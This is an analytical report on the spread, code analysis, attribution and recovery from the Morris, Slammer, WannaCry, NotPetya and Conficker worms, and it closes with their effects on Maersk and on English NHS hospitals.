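| Fuller analysis | Papers dated 29 November 1988 and 9 February 1989 | First study of the spread after a week | Account of the code within 28 hours | Flaws in the encryption found later |

### Berkeley and MIT in 1988

The Morris worm's starting time comes from Cornell's mail logs and is about an hour earlier than Spafford's estimate. Eichin and Rochlis give most of the chronology. Peter Yee of NASA's Ames laboratory posted the first public description at 2:28 AM on 3 November, explaining how the worm used the mail program. At 5:58 AM Keith Bostic of Berkeley posted a fix that turned off the mail program's debugging feature. He also advised administrators to rename their compiler and linker, because the worm needed both to build itself on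 a new machine. Renaming them gave some protection even if the worm had entry methods that nobody had found yet.

Ed Wang at Berkeley worked out the worm's attack on the finger service at about 8 AM and sent a message to a colleague, who did not read it until the crisis was over. At MIT, Ron Hoffmann noticed at about 6 PM that the worm was running on a machine that people had thought immune. It was using an account that only the finger service used. A detailed description of the attack followed at 7:21 PM, and Bostic posted a repaired version of the service at 10:18 PM.

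Andy Sudduth identified the finger flaw in an anonymous warning at 3:34 AM, but the message got stuck at a mail relay. If it had arrived promptly, administrators could have closed that route more than 18 hours before Bostic's repair. The MIT team first saw the warning on Saturday afternoon, when the outbreak was largely over.

MIT had copies of the worm by 1:30 PM on Thursday, but serious work on the code began only after midnight. The team set out to decompile it, reconstructing readable source code from the machine code. Mark Eichin divided the program into routines and shared them out. Others tried to infect a test machine on an isolated network, but they first had to decompile enough of the worm to know what input it needed to start. They had it running by 3:40 AM.

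One false lead was the address of a computer at Berkeley, which appeared in the code. For hours the team wondered what messages the worm was sending there. Tim Shepard searched traffic he had recorded on Thursday morning and found nothing unusual going to that address, because the worm had never sent the messages.

By noon on Friday, 43 hours after the launch, the team could tell reporters that the worm did not destroy data or try to. An administrator who found all the files intact could not have known this, because the worm might have contained code set to destroy data later.

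### The dispute over publishing the code

On Saturday the researchers argued on a mailing list about whether to release the decompiled source. The MIT team decided to publish a description of how the worm worked but keep the code private for now. They reasoned that writing a new worm from a description took far more knowledge than adding "a new, destructive line or two" to finished source code and recompiling it. Jerry Saltzer, also at MIT, argued that the code should eventually be released. Eichin and Rochlis thought this might be possible after sites had time to fix the flaws.

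The following Wednesday, Rich Kulawiec of Purdue University offered other researchers a disassembler and its output from the worm. A disassembler turns machine code into symbolic instructions, which are much harder to read and change than source code. The government's National Computer Security Center called several people at Purdue, the matter reached the university's president, and Purdue deleted the file. Eichin and Rochlis thought the Center was worried about the wrong thing, since any infected site could easily produce the same instructions.

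In the later case of WannaCry, someone removed the kill switch by editing the compiled program, without the source code. The resulting version could spread but not encrypt files. Keeping source code private probably makes a worm harder to modify, but it does not prevent small changes.

### Slammer's 376 bytes

Slammer's entire program was 376 bytes long, shorter than some email signatures, as Kaminski (2003) pointed out in *The Beauty of the Worm*. Network headers brought each packet to 404 bytes. Every packet contained the whole worm, so anyone who recorded the traffic had a copy to study, even if none of their machines was infected. According to CAIDA's *Analysis of the Sapphire Worm*, the constant packet size also made the worm's traffic easy to recognise.

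At 07:11 UTC Michael Bacarella warned the security mailing list Bugtraq about the worm, using the subject line to tell people to block port 1434. At 12:07 cstone (2003) replied with a link to an annotated disassembly and a summary of the worm: "all it does is send itself to pseudorandomly generated hosts". Three hours later Maiffret (2003) published the security company eEye's analysis in *SQL Sapphire Worm Analysis*, and Murphy (2003) announced another before midnight in *Sapphire SQL Worm Analysis Complete*.

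A program this short has little room to hide anything, so one person could read all of it in a morning and be confident that it had no payload. Checking a large program might take a team weeks, and they could still miss a rarely used routine.

Analysts could learn much less from the code about who wrote it. Two days after the outbreak, *Slammer Source Code Provides Clues* (Fisher, 2003) reported that signatures in the code pointed to a Chinese group called the Honker Union, though experts urged caution. That caution was justified. Weaver and colleagues noted that part of the worm came from an already published exploit, so a resemblance to someone else's code was weak evidence of who wrote the worm.

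None of this work could have limited the spread. By the time cstone's disassembly appeared, Slammer had been spreading for about 40 times as long as it took to infect 90 percent of its victims. Even Bacarella's alarm came an hour and a half too late for most of them. The analysis still helped with the clean-up, because administrators learned from it that they did not have to look for damaged files.

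### Running WannaCry and reading it

Marcus Hutchins learned how WannaCry spread by running it on a test machine. He writes on MalwareTech that the program encrypted the machine's files and then began contacting random addresses through the port Windows uses for file sharing. He immediately suspected that it used one of the leaked NSA exploits and asked other researchers to check whether their samples did the same.

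Reading the code was at first less helpful for understanding the kill switch. Hutchins had seen a screenshot of the routine that checked the web address, but it did not show what the rest of the program did with the result. He learned that only by running the worm twice, once with the connection and once without it.

He had already registered the address by then, so a faster analysis would have spared him a fright but would not have ended the outbreak sooner, although noticing the outbreak earlier might have.

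### Why NotPetya's victims could not buy back their files

NotPetya looked like ransomware, and Kaspersky's *Schroedinger's Pet(ya)* (2017) described it that way on the day of the attack. On 28 June Suiche compared it with Petya, the 2016 ransomware on which it was based. Petya had saved the start of the disk in a reversible form, but NotPetya overwrote 18 sectors there without keeping a copy. Suiche therefore concluded that it was a wiper.

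This was not very strong evidence. According to SecurityWeek, Hutchins objected that a standard Windows installation keeps nothing in those sectors. Suiche agreed that the sectors were mostly unused but thought overwriting them could do harm on some machines.

A few hours after Suiche's post, Kaspersky's *ExPetr/Petya/NotPetya is a Wiper, Not Ransomware* gave a better reason to call NotPetya a wiper. Ransomware of this type shows each victim an "installation ID" containing the information attackers need to recover that victim's decryption key. The ID that NotPetya displayed was random data, so the attackers could not have worked out the key from it, even for victims who paid. One reader objected that the attackers might have kept a table of IDs and keys, but each infected machine would then have had to send them its key, and Kaspersky described no such message.

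Analysts therefore knew within about a day that paying was useless, but they did not yet know whether the attackers had intended this. In *48 hours after initial reports, many mysteries remain around the latest ransomware/wiper*, Grooten (2017) warned that malware authors sometimes make strange mistakes. He recalled that when the Shadow Brokers leaked the NSA's exploits, several researchers reported that the exploits worked on fully patched Windows machines, but their test machines lacked a recent update. Grooten thought the researchers had been too eager to prove what they already believed.

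The word "wiper" also turned out to be too strong for some disks. NotPetya's disk encryption combined the original data with a stream of pseudo-random bytes, the keystream, using an operation called exclusive-or (XOR):

encrypted byte = original byte XOR keystream byte

Anyone who knows the original value of an encrypted byte can work out the keystream byte used to encrypt it. This is normally of little use, because a sound cipher does not reuse its keystream. However, CrowdStrike's *Full Decryption of Systems Encrypted by Petya/NotPetya* explains that NotPetya's keystream repeated after only 4 megabytes. Keystream recovered from a Windows file with known contents could therefore decrypt a victim's own documents elsewhere on the disk.

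CrowdStrike collected almost 340,000 files from 11 Windows installations to use as known originals. On a test disk, it recovered about 48 percent of the keystream, which was enough to restore 995 of 1,000 files. It also tested a small number of disks from real victims. On all but one, it recovered 74 to 98 percent of the keystream and could decrypt almost all the encrypted files. It had no originals of the victims' files, so it checked the decrypted files by eye.

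Positive Technologies published a similar method and tested it on one victim's disk. It may take several hours per disk, and works only where NotPetya had administrator rights and encrypted the whole disk. Before the disk was encrypted, NotPetya's main program had separately encrypted certain types of file, and recovering the keystream does not decrypt them. The methods came too late for companies that had already erased their disks to rebuild.

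### Naming the attacker

Governments took much longer to say publicly who was responsible for NotPetya. The UK Foreign Office blamed the Russian military in February 2018, in *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*. The Australian Government (2018) followed on 16 February, nearly eight months after the attack, citing advice from its intelligence agencies and consultations with the United States and Britain.

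Criminal charges over NotPetya came more than three years after the attack. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment of Destructive* (2020) announced an indictment, which is not a conviction, accusing four named officers of developing parts of the worm.

Defenders could disconnect machines or install patches without knowing who the attacker was. The delay in attribution matters more for deterrence, because a government cannot punish an attacker it has not identified. It also meant that companies had to decide how to respond without official confirmation that a state was responsible.

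### Conficker's changing code

A worm's author can make an analysis out of date by releasing new versions. Conficker's author did this several times between November 2008 and April 2009, according to The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011). Researchers fairly easily worked out the formula that generated the 250 daily addresses of the first version, A, so defenders knew which ones to register.

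Version B appeared on 29 December. It could also spread on USB drives, disabled some antivirus programs, avoided addresses associated with security researchers and included features meant to hinder reverse engineering. On 12 February 2009 the Working Group publicly announced its effort to block the addresses the worm contacted for updates. Within about a week, researchers found a version that could receive updates without contacting them.

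Version C followed within weeks and raised the daily list from 250 addresses to 50,000, spread across more than 100 national and general domains such as .com. Symantec called this a direct response to the Working Group's registrations. The defenders now needed registries around the world to cooperate, and some would not act without a court order. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, concluded that blocking addresses in this way "does not scale".

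The new list also had a cost for the attackers. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 addresses a day, chosen at random, so any one address had a 1 percent chance of being among them. If the attackers managed to register n addresses, the share of machines that would reach at least one of them that day was approximately

1 − 0.99^n

Under version C, one address would reach 1 percent of the machines, ten would reach about 10 percent, and 100 would reach 63 percent. Under version A, a single address that the defenders missed could reach every infected machine that was online. Version C therefore gave the defenders 200 times as many addresses to block but made each missed address much less serious.

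This advantage was smaller than it looks, because machines with version C could also pass updates directly to each other. Some members of the Working Group thought these direct updates were the real threat and the long list was meant to waste their time.

Reverse engineering still gave the defenders a valuable warning, because the program contained the start date for the longer list, 1 April. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) dates the discovery of this version to 4 March, so the group had four weeks to prepare. The research institute SRI had published a first analysis by 8 March. Several people told The Rendon Group that an analysis that took six months would have come far too late.

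Understanding Conficker did not give defenders control of it. The worm rejected any update without a digital signature that only its authors could produce, so defenders could not order infected machines to delete it, even if they owned an address it contacted for updates. The French police later used this method to remove another worm, Retadup. Symantec wrote that nobody could take over Conficker's network without the authors' private key, although some people interviewed by The Rendon Group thought it possible with considerable effort. In October 2009, long after researchers had described every version in detail, about seven million machines were still infected.

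### What faster analysis would have changed

AI tools that speed up reverse engineering would help most where reading the code is the slow step. The Morris worm is the best example. MIT had a copy by early Thursday afternoon, and the finger attack was in the code. If a tool had explained the program within half an hour, the team would have known about that attack four hours sooner, and would have known that night, rather than the next day, that the worm contained no code to destroy files.

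Faster analysis would have helped less in the other outbreaks. Slammer had finished spreading before anyone raised a public alarm. WannaCry's analysts spent most of the critical time noticing the outbreak and getting a sample. With NotPetya, faster analysis might have stopped a few victims from paying but would not have saved machines that had already gone down. Even Conficker's defenders spent more effort persuading registries to cooperate than decoding the formula.

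Attackers can benefit from automation too. Conficker's developers released five versions in under five months, and researchers needed days or weeks to analyse some of them. If an attacker could produce a substantially different version every day, defenders would have to work much faster to keep up. A worm that wrote its attacks as it spread would be even harder to keep up with, because one captured copy might no longer represent the others.

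### The Gauss payload

Analysts cannot read some code, however fast they work. Gauss, a spying program discovered in 2012, had infected more than 2,500 machines, mostly in the Middle East, by Kaspersky's count. It carried an encrypted payload but not the key. Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload* explains that Gauss calculated a possible key from the names of folders on each computer it reached. Only the intended target's folder names would produce the right key, so the payload would run only there.

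Kaspersky fully understood this mechanism. Its analysts could tell from the way Gauss checked the names that the target had a program whose folder name began with a special symbol such as "~" or was written in a script such as Arabic or Hebrew. They tried millions of combinations without success and then asked the public for help. The encrypted section was large enough to hold code for sabotaging industrial equipment, like Stuxnet's, but its size does not show what it contained.

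More skill at reading code would not have supplied the missing information, because it was on somebody else's computer. The researcher Boldizsár Bencsáth said in Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* that he did not expect anyone to break the encryption without more information from victims. No one appears to have publicly described the payload's contents since.

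## What was restored and what was lost for good

Repairing the damage from a worm can involve five kinds of work: restarting computers and closing the hole that let the worm in, reinstalling software, restoring data, restoring the accounts and permissions that let people log in, and making up the business lost in the meantime.

| | Morris | SQL Slammer | WannaCry | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
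| Restart and close the way in | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but seldom enough |
| Reinstall software | No | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| Restore data | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Restore accounts and permissions | No | No | Rarely | Yes, where domain controllers went down |
| Make up lost business | Delayed work and mail | Cancelled flights, failed cash machines | Halted factories, hospital disruption | Shipping, deliveries, vaccine production |

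Machines infected by the Morris worm or Slammer needed only a restart and a fix. Slammer existed only in a machine's memory, so switching the machine off removed it, and the patch kept it from returning. To get rid of the Morris worm in 1988, administrators had to kill its copies and block the routes it used to get in. At the University of Utah, where they had only killed the copies, reinfection undid the work within half an hour.

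Lost business is the hardest thing to recover completely. Some customers wait, so a shipping line still gets paid for a container that arrives a week late, but others go to a competitor.

### WannaCry's keys

WannaCry used public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock data with a public key but only the holder of the matching private key can unlock it. The scheme had four steps:

1. The attackers made a pair of keys, put the public one in the worm and kept the private one.
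2. On each infected machine, the worm made a new pair of keys for that machine.
3. It encrypted each file with a separate key, which only the machine's private key could recover.
4. It locked the machine's private key with the attackers' public key, saved the locked copy on the disk and erased the original from memory.

A victim therefore needed the attackers to unlock one small file. McAfee's *Is WannaCry Really Ransomware?* describes a test of whether the rest of the process worked. Researchers ran the worm under a debugger, a tool that can pause a program and inspect its memory. They copied the machine's private key before WannaCry erased it, then gave it to WannaCry's own decryption program, which unlocked all the files.

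WannaCry's attackers could not tell which victims had paid, so they did not know whose key to return. The ransom was $300 in bitcoin for each infection, according to Fortune (2017). When a victim pressed "Check Payment", the worm sent the attackers the machine's random identifier and locked key. But the money went to one of three bitcoin addresses that all the victims shared, and nothing connected a payment to an identifier. Symantec's explanation, reported by SecurityWeek, was that a bug had stopped the worm from giving each victim a separate address.

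The WannaCry attackers couldn't tell who had paid, so they asked victims to send their bitcoin wallet addresses. In McAfee's limited tests, no decryption key came back even after payment. Two days into the outbreak, Check Point Research knew of nobody who had recovered files, although the attackers' three bitcoin addresses had received more than $33,000. However, ITPro's *WannaCry's ghost is still wreaking havoc five years on* cites reports that some victims got their files back just by telling the attackers they had paid. Both could be true, since attackers who can't check payments have to either ignore victims or take their word for it.

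WannaCry also offered to unlock ten files free as a demonstration. Check Point found that these files had their own private key, stored on the victim's machine, so a successful demonstration was no evidence that the attackers would unlock the rest.

Few victims risked paying. Fortune reported that the three ransom addresses held about $140,000 when someone emptied them in August 2017, less than the $250,000 sometimes quoted. At $300 or more per victim, that is at most about 470 payments, or one for every 490 infected machines.

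### Keys left in memory

Some victims could recover their keys without the attackers. WannaCry made RSA keys, which are built from two large prime numbers, p and q. The public key contains their product

n = p × q

and anyone who knows p and q can calculate the private key. Working them out from n alone is impractical for keys of the size WannaCry used. The worm erased the private key properly, but the Windows functions it relied on left the primes in memory. Adrien Guinet, a French security researcher, wrote a program called Wannakey that searched for them there. Benjamin Delpy, the author of Mimikatz, used the same method in a tool called WanaKiwi, which also put the recovered key into a form that WannaCry's decryption program would accept.

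Suiche, who helped Delpy test WanaKiwi, first wrote that the method worked only on Windows XP, then corrected himself to say that it also worked on Windows 7. Working on Windows 7 made the method far more useful, since nearly all of WannaCry's victims ran that version. The tests he listed were on 32-bit versions.

WanaKiwi came out about a week after the outbreak began, just before the first victims' payment deadline. It worked only if nobody had restarted the computer and no other program had reused the part of memory that held the primes. Fortune (2017) reported the researchers' own warning about restarting. These conditions probably ruled out most victims, because many people restart a misbehaving computer before trying anything else, and few offices leave one untouched for a week. Nobody appears to have counted how many machines WanaKiwi unlocked.

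WannaCry also treated files differently depending on where they were stored. McAfee found that victims could sometimes recover files from USB drives and secondary disks, because deleting a file usually leaves its contents on the disk until something else overwrites them. Files on the desktop and in the Documents folder, where many people keep their work, were the hardest to recover. Some online storage services kept older versions that the worm had not encrypted.

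### NotPetya's two stages

*Emulating NotPetya bootloader with Miasm* (Guinet, 2020) describes how NotPetya encrypted data in two stages, with a different key for each. While Windows was still running, the program made a key and encrypted certain types of file with it. It then encrypted that key with the attackers' public key, much as WannaCry had done. If it had administrator rights, it also replaced the code that starts the computer.

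The second stage began when the machine restarted. The new code showed a fake disk-repair message while it encrypted the master file table (the disk's index) and the beginning of many files. It then erased the encryption key.

Kaspersky found that the identifier on the victim's screen was random data. Malwarebytes' *EternalPetya and the lost Salsa20 key* (2017) added that NotPetya generated the identifier before making the disk key, so the identifier couldn't have contained that key.

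The files encrypted in the first stage could in principle be decrypted with the attackers' private key. Suiche noticed that README.txt, a text file NotPetya left on the disk, contained a second identifier in another format, and this one did hold the locked file key. About a week after the attack, people claiming to be the attackers offered to sell their private key for 100 bitcoins, then worth about $250,000. Motherboard sent them an encrypted Word document, supplied by Anton Cherepanov of the security company ESET, and they returned it correctly decrypted two hours later.

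The sellers clearly had the key, but they had decrypted only one small file. When Motherboard sent a second file, they didn't reply. Cherepanov and Suiche both thought that bugs in NotPetya might prevent anyone from decrypting files larger than 1 megabyte. SecurityWeek reported that the offer excluded boot disks, which fits the finding that the disk key was gone.

Researchers, by contrast, could undo much of the disk stage because of a flaw in NotPetya's encryption, but they couldn't unlock the files from the first stage without the attackers' private key. A victim whose machine had gone through both stages would have needed the researchers' method to reach README.txt and then the attackers' key to open the files. The original Petya's creator published a master key for it, but Tom's Hardware's *Petya Ransomware Maker Releases Master Key For File Decryption* notes that the key was no use against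 NotPetya.

A victim's best response in the first few minutes also depended on the worm. CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU's institutions, advised that switching a machine off as soon as NotPetya's fake repair message appeared could save some files. But switching off a machine infected with WannaCry destroyed the primes that WanaKiwi needed. Someone who saw a strange message in June 2017 had no easy way to know which advice applied.

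### How researchers recovered some disks

A flaw in how NotPetya used its cipher let researchers recover some disks. NotPetya was supposed to encrypt each part of the disk with a new part of the cipher's long keystream. CrowdStrike's *Decrypting NotPetya/Petya* explains that the program gave the cipher the disk sector number instead of the position in bytes. A sector is 512 bytes long, so moving one sector along the disk moved the keystream along by only one byte, and neighbouring sectors shared almost all of their keystream. After about 4 million sectors, or 2 gigabytes of disk, NotPetya had used only 4 megabytes of keystream and started again from the beginning.

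The master file table was the easiest part to recover, because its records all have the same layout and many of their bytes are predictable. On a test machine, CrowdStrike recovered all but nine of 27,984 records. Its program took between 2 and 30 minutes, depending on the size of the table. Windows keeps very small files inside the table, so recovering the table also recovered those files. The disk stage had encrypted only the first 1,024 bytes of each larger file.

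A company with spare disks could have installed them and kept its most important encrypted disks in case the data could be recovered later. But in the first days it had no reason to expect that anyone would find a flaw in the encryption, and experts were telling victims that the damage was permanent.

### What happened at Maersk

Maersk is the best-documented victim of any of the four worms. The accounts come from the company's reports to investors, its executives' later talks, and Andy Greenberg's 2018 article in *WIRED*, which is the main source for Steinberg and colleagues. Maersk's accounts and Greenberg's agree on the outline but differ on many details.

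In Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* (2019), Adam Banks, Maersk's technology chief at the time, said that the day before the attack, an administrator with rights over the whole network had logged in to the server that ran M.E.Doc to make an inventory. The first password NotPetya stole there therefore gave it access to the rest of the company's network. Banks said the worm infected 55,000 personal computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes. He also said that Maersk had patched against EternalBlue, which is hard to reconcile with the warnings about patching that Steinberg and colleagues describe, but stolen passwords would have let NotPetya in either way.

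Staff took two hours to disconnect the global network according to Steinberg and colleagues, or six to eight hours according to Banks in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025). If the seven-minute figure is roughly right, they disconnected it too late for almost every machine. In the Copenhagen office, eight of 3,492 computers still worked.

The recovery team found backups for most of Maersk's individual servers. NotPetya attacked only Windows, so it had not infected the company's mainframes, its Linux machines or the network that stored its data, but the index that listed the backups was on an infected server. The team found no backup of the directory of accounts and permissions. The domain controllers, which held it, had served as one another's backup, and only the one caught in the power cut survived.

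Steinberg and colleagues put this machine in Ghana, where the office's internet connection was too slow to send the data. An employee carried the data to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew to Britain. Banks puts the machine in Lagos, Nigeria, and says the company jet collected the drive. Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's security chief a year after the attack, also names Lagos in Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* (2019), but says the machine went to Copenhagen. Ghana seems more likely, because a handover in Nigeria would explain why the other accounts name Lagos. The accounts agree that only one copy survived, and two former managers of Maersk's account systems also speak of a "sole surviving copy" in the podcast The Ransomware Files.

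Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave the best-known figures for the rebuild at the World Economic Forum in 2018. He said that the company had reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 personal computers and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job that would normally take six months, as CIO Dive reported. A year later, Banks said that 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 of 6,200 servers and about 1,000 of 1,200 applications had been destroyed. The two men's figures for computers and servers roughly agree, but Snabe's figure for applications is more than double Banks's, perhaps because they were counting different things.

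Maersk chose to rebuild from a single clean version of Windows instead of waiting for a way to remove the worm. Banks says this saved eight to ten days. The company planned to send the clean version to its offices on USB sticks, but no shop had enough, so it sent the files over the networks of Microsoft, IBM and the consulting firm Deloitte to those firms' local offices, where people copied them onto sticks. Maersk also trained sales and support staff to set up computers so that its technicians could work on harder problems.

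Ten days was not the whole recovery, as the other dates show.

| Stage of recovery | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Port operations restarted | First days | Steinberg and colleagues |
| Accounts and permissions restored | 9 days of work | Powell |
| Servers and personal computers reinstalled | 10 days | Snabe |
| Staff had their computers back | Nearly 2 weeks | Steinberg and colleagues |
| "All recoverable applications" running | Within 50 days | Maersk's report to investors |
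| Full recovery | Nearly 2 months, or 3 months | Steinberg and colleagues; Banks |

Snabe's figure measures how quickly Maersk reinstalled software. Recovery took longer for a customer trying to find a container or an employee waiting for a laptop. But even three months is quick for a company that had lost nearly all of its Windows machines.

Snabe also said that shipping volume fell by 20 percent while the company was working without its computers. Maersk never got that business back. If the disruption lasted ten days, the loss amounts to two days of normal shipping, or about 2 percent of a quarter. CIO Dive reports that the shipping line's volumes fell by 2.5 percent because customers booked elsewhere, which is consistent with this estimate if the figure is for the quarter.

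### If the last copy had gone too

Maersk had an intact copy of its directory only because the power had gone out in that office. Powell says the staff thought they had "nothing to restart the network with", but Banks estimates that the surviving copy saved as much as four weeks, which suggests Maersk could have recovered without it, only more slowly.

The lower estimate is plausible because a directory describes an organisation that still exists. The employees still knew who they were and what they did, so the company could have created their accounts again, slowly and with many errors. But nobody can reconstruct a customer's order or a laboratory's measurements if the only record is gone.

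Maersk may also have been able to recover its directory by decrypting a domain controller. Banks says that Microsoft broke NotPetya's encryption, but that each machine needed separate treatment, which made the method impractical for tens of thousands of computers. To get the directory back, however, Maersk would have needed only one of its 150 domain controllers. Banks did not say how long the method took or how complete the results were, so it might not have produced a usable copy. But even a chance of recovering one good disk out of 150 would have been very valuable.

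If volume had stayed 20 percent down for four more weeks, Maersk would have lost another five or six days' worth of shipping, about 6 percent of a quarter, and customers might have become less patient. The power cut therefore probably saved Maersk weeks of disruption and a great deal of money. The power cut is weaker evidence that Maersk would never have recovered without it.

Apart from the power cut, Maersk was also fortunate that NotPetya could not erase its storage network. If it had, the company would have lost its server backups too, and the surviving directory would have let employees log in to systems with no data in them.

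### Permanent losses on record

There is little firm evidence of what victims lost for good. The most careful statement comes from FedEx, whose European subsidiary TNT Express also used M.E.Doc. On 30 June 2017, three days after the attack, FedEx told customers that its teams were "making solid progress". On 17 July, FedEx (2017) told investors that all TNT depots were open but much of the work still depended on manual processes. It could not estimate when services would be fully restored, and said it was "reasonably possible" that TNT would never restore all its systems or recover all its critical business data.

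The second statement deserves more weight than the first, because a company can face legal trouble for misleading its investors. But a company also has reason to warn investors about anything that might go wrong. The filing shows that TNT did not know almost three weeks after the attack whether it could recover everything, though it does not establish that TNT lost the data.

Maersk (2017) told investors on 16 August that "all recoverable applications are up and running". The word "recoverable" suggests that some applications were not, but the company named none. It also reported no loss of data to third parties, which means that nobody stole data, but Maersk could still have lost some itself. Banks said that the worm destroyed about 1,000 applications, but this is weak evidence of permanent loss, since staff could reinstall an application and load its data from a backup.

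The largest claim is the Ukrainian official's, that NotPetya wiped a tenth of the country's computers and left half of those beyond recovery. If the security vendor's guess of 500,000 infections in Ukraine is also right, the country had about five million computers, and about 250,000 of them were unrecoverable. That total isn't absurd for a population of more than 40 million, but the official's and the vendor's figures are both guesses, so their rough agreement is weak support for either.

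The meaning of "beyond recovery" is also unclear. NotPetya damaged the contents of disks but not the hardware, so owners could reinstall the software on almost any infected computer. The official presumably meant the data. If so, he may have counted disks that CrowdStrike's method could later have decrypted, though a small business in Ukraine was unlikely to have kept its encrypted disks or found someone to decrypt them. The claim suggests that losses in Ukraine were large, but it does not provide a reliable number.

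There is not even a rough figure for the files lost to WannaCry. Many people must have lost files, since few paid and WanaKiwi worked only under narrow conditions, but most had no reason to tell anyone except perhaps the police.

### Victims missing from the record

Nearly all the detailed evidence about recovery from NotPetya comes from large companies. Powell estimated that the attack damaged about 600 companies worldwide, while Banks spoke of 7,000. Neither explained his figure, and both are small compared with the roughly one million businesses that used M.E.Doc.

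Large companies leave records because they have to tell investors about serious losses. A ten-person firm in Kharkiv that lost its accounts had no such duty, and if it closed as a result, nobody was left to describe publicly what had happened. Some large victims kept quiet too. Powell said that two American companies fared worse than Maersk and had never revealed it, although he would not name them or say how he knew. Secrecy was common in shipping even before NotPetya. Andrew Kinsey of the insurer Allianz told Reuters that there had been "a lot of non-reporting" of breaches on ships (*Global Shipping Giant Maersk Is Reeling From the Ransomware Fallout*, Fortune, 2017).

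This probably makes recovery look more successful than it was. Companies that recovered well have more reason to publicize it, and Banks noted that the World Economic Forum treats Maersk as a model. Small firms were also less likely to have backups or anyone who knew how to use them. A firm with three computers can reinstall them in a day, though, and may keep its accounts on an unplugged USB stick. But if the stick was plugged in or didn't exist, the firm had no equivalent of Maersk's 150 domain controllers, one of which might be offline by chance.

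### What made recovery possible

Offline copies mattered most. Powell believes that NotPetya's makers designed it to destroy online backups. A simpler explanation is that Maersk's backup domain controllers were on the same network as everything else, so the worm reached them too. Powell and Banks both concluded that a backup is unsafe while it is connected to the network. Banks recommended disconnecting backups in a weekly rotation, but said in 2019 that nobody had yet found a good way to do this with cloud backups.

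With a weekly rotation, a company that restores last week's copy loses up to a week of work, three and a half days on average. That loss matters a great deal for a shipping company's bookings but matters little for a directory of accounts, because few employees join or leave in a week.

Maersk could also call on thousands of people. Up to 600 worked at its emergency centre in Britain at once, and Banks says that 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joined his own staff of 2,000. Companies that NotPetya had missed lent him engineers, which he credits to Maersk's openness about the attack. But this help also depended on most of the world's technicians having working computers and no emergency of their own. When Banks called Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, Nadella told him he had already received a similar call that day. If 50 companies had each needed as many outsiders as Maersk, they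 would have needed half a million in total.

Hardware was less of a constraint, since the infected machines worked again once staff reinstalled their software. The shortage of USB sticks shows that a cheap item can hold up a large recovery when a company needs thousands at once.

Manual work kept goods moving in the meantime. Dockworkers at Maersk's terminal in Tacoma, Washington, "did everything on paper", their union's president told Reuters, though unloading slowed severely. Employees elsewhere took orders through WhatsApp and personal Gmail accounts, which ran on other companies' servers. The crews never lost control of the ships. Banks says 95 percent of containers still arrived on time, because port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the documents later.

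Maersk's emergency plans covered the loss of a port or a ship but assumed that the computers would be working, so employees improvised, and customs officials chose to trust them. The improvised work succeeded partly because most cargo can wait. Staff gave priority to refrigerated containers, which needed temporary power before the food inside spoiled. A hospital has far more work that can't wait.

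## Effects on hospitals, emergency services, utilities and factories

When a worm disrupts a hospital, patients who miss urgent treatment can be permanently harmed, even if the hospital later restores every computer and record. Slammer, WannaCry and NotPetya all disrupted services that people's safety depended on. No death has been publicly linked to any of the three, but hardly anyone looked carefully for such deaths.

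### WannaCry in the English health service

England's National Health Service (NHS) runs its hospitals through local organisations called trusts. WannaCry affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog. The worm locked devices at 34 trusts, 25 of which ran acute hospitals. The other 46 reported disruption and were counted as uninfected, although some had a few infected devices. WannaCry also infected 595 family doctors' practices and eight other organisations.

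Many of the 46 trusts had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution because no central advice reached them in time. Others shared records with an infected trust or had disconnected from the network that links NHS sites. Precautions and shared systems therefore disrupted more trusts than the encryption did.

At infected trusts, staff could not open patient records or send test results to family doctors. The worm infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 percent of the NHS total, and trusts disconnected other equipment to protect it. Some hospitals could not send MRI scans to doctors elsewhere in the same hospital. Staff wrote notes on paper, which someone later had to type in, and shared information over WhatsApp on their own phones.

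Most emergency care continued. Five of the 25 infected acute trusts diverted ambulances to other hospitals, and two more needed outside help to keep treating patients. On 16 May, four days after the attack, two hospitals were still turning some patients away. NHS England, which led the response, declared the emergency over on 19 May. Nobody recorded how many ambulances or patients went elsewhere, so the effect on travel times is unknown.

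NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments, including operations. That count left out repeat outpatient appointments, so NHS England estimated a total of 19,494 from the normal ratio of repeat to first appointments. At least 139 patients with urgent referrals for possible cancer had appointments cancelled.

The timing helped because WannaCry struck on a Friday and most family doctors close at weekends, which gave technicians two days to install patches before Monday. The kill switch also spared some trusts. Machines at another 21 trusts tried to contact the kill switch's address, but no one there was locked out. Some of these trusts may have caught the worm after Marcus Hutchins registered the address, while others may only have been investigating it. If all 21 had caught it a few hours earlier, 55 trusts would have been locked out instead of 34.

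NHS organisations reported no harm to patients, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. NHS England relied on trusts to report harm through the usual channels, and staff whose computers were down could not use the electronic system for reporting safety incidents.

### What the hospital statistics could have missed

The best study of the effects on patients is *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019). The researchers used national records of admissions, outpatient appointments and visits to accident and emergency (A&E) departments from April to June 2017. They compared the seven days from 12 May with the other weeks in those three months, leaving out the two weeks on either side of the attack. They then compared the change at infected trusts with the change at uninfected ones, which removes the effect of anything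 that influenced all hospitals that week.

Activity across the whole country was not unusual, but infected trusts did noticeably less.

| Daily average at an infected trust | Change during the WannaCry week |
|---|---|
| All admissions | 12.8 fewer (6%) |
| Emergency admissions | 4.8 fewer (4%) |
| Planned admissions | 10.9 fewer (9%) |
| A&E visits | 19.4 fewer (6%) |
| Outpatient cancellations | 59.7 more (50%) |
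| Deaths in A&E | No measurable change |

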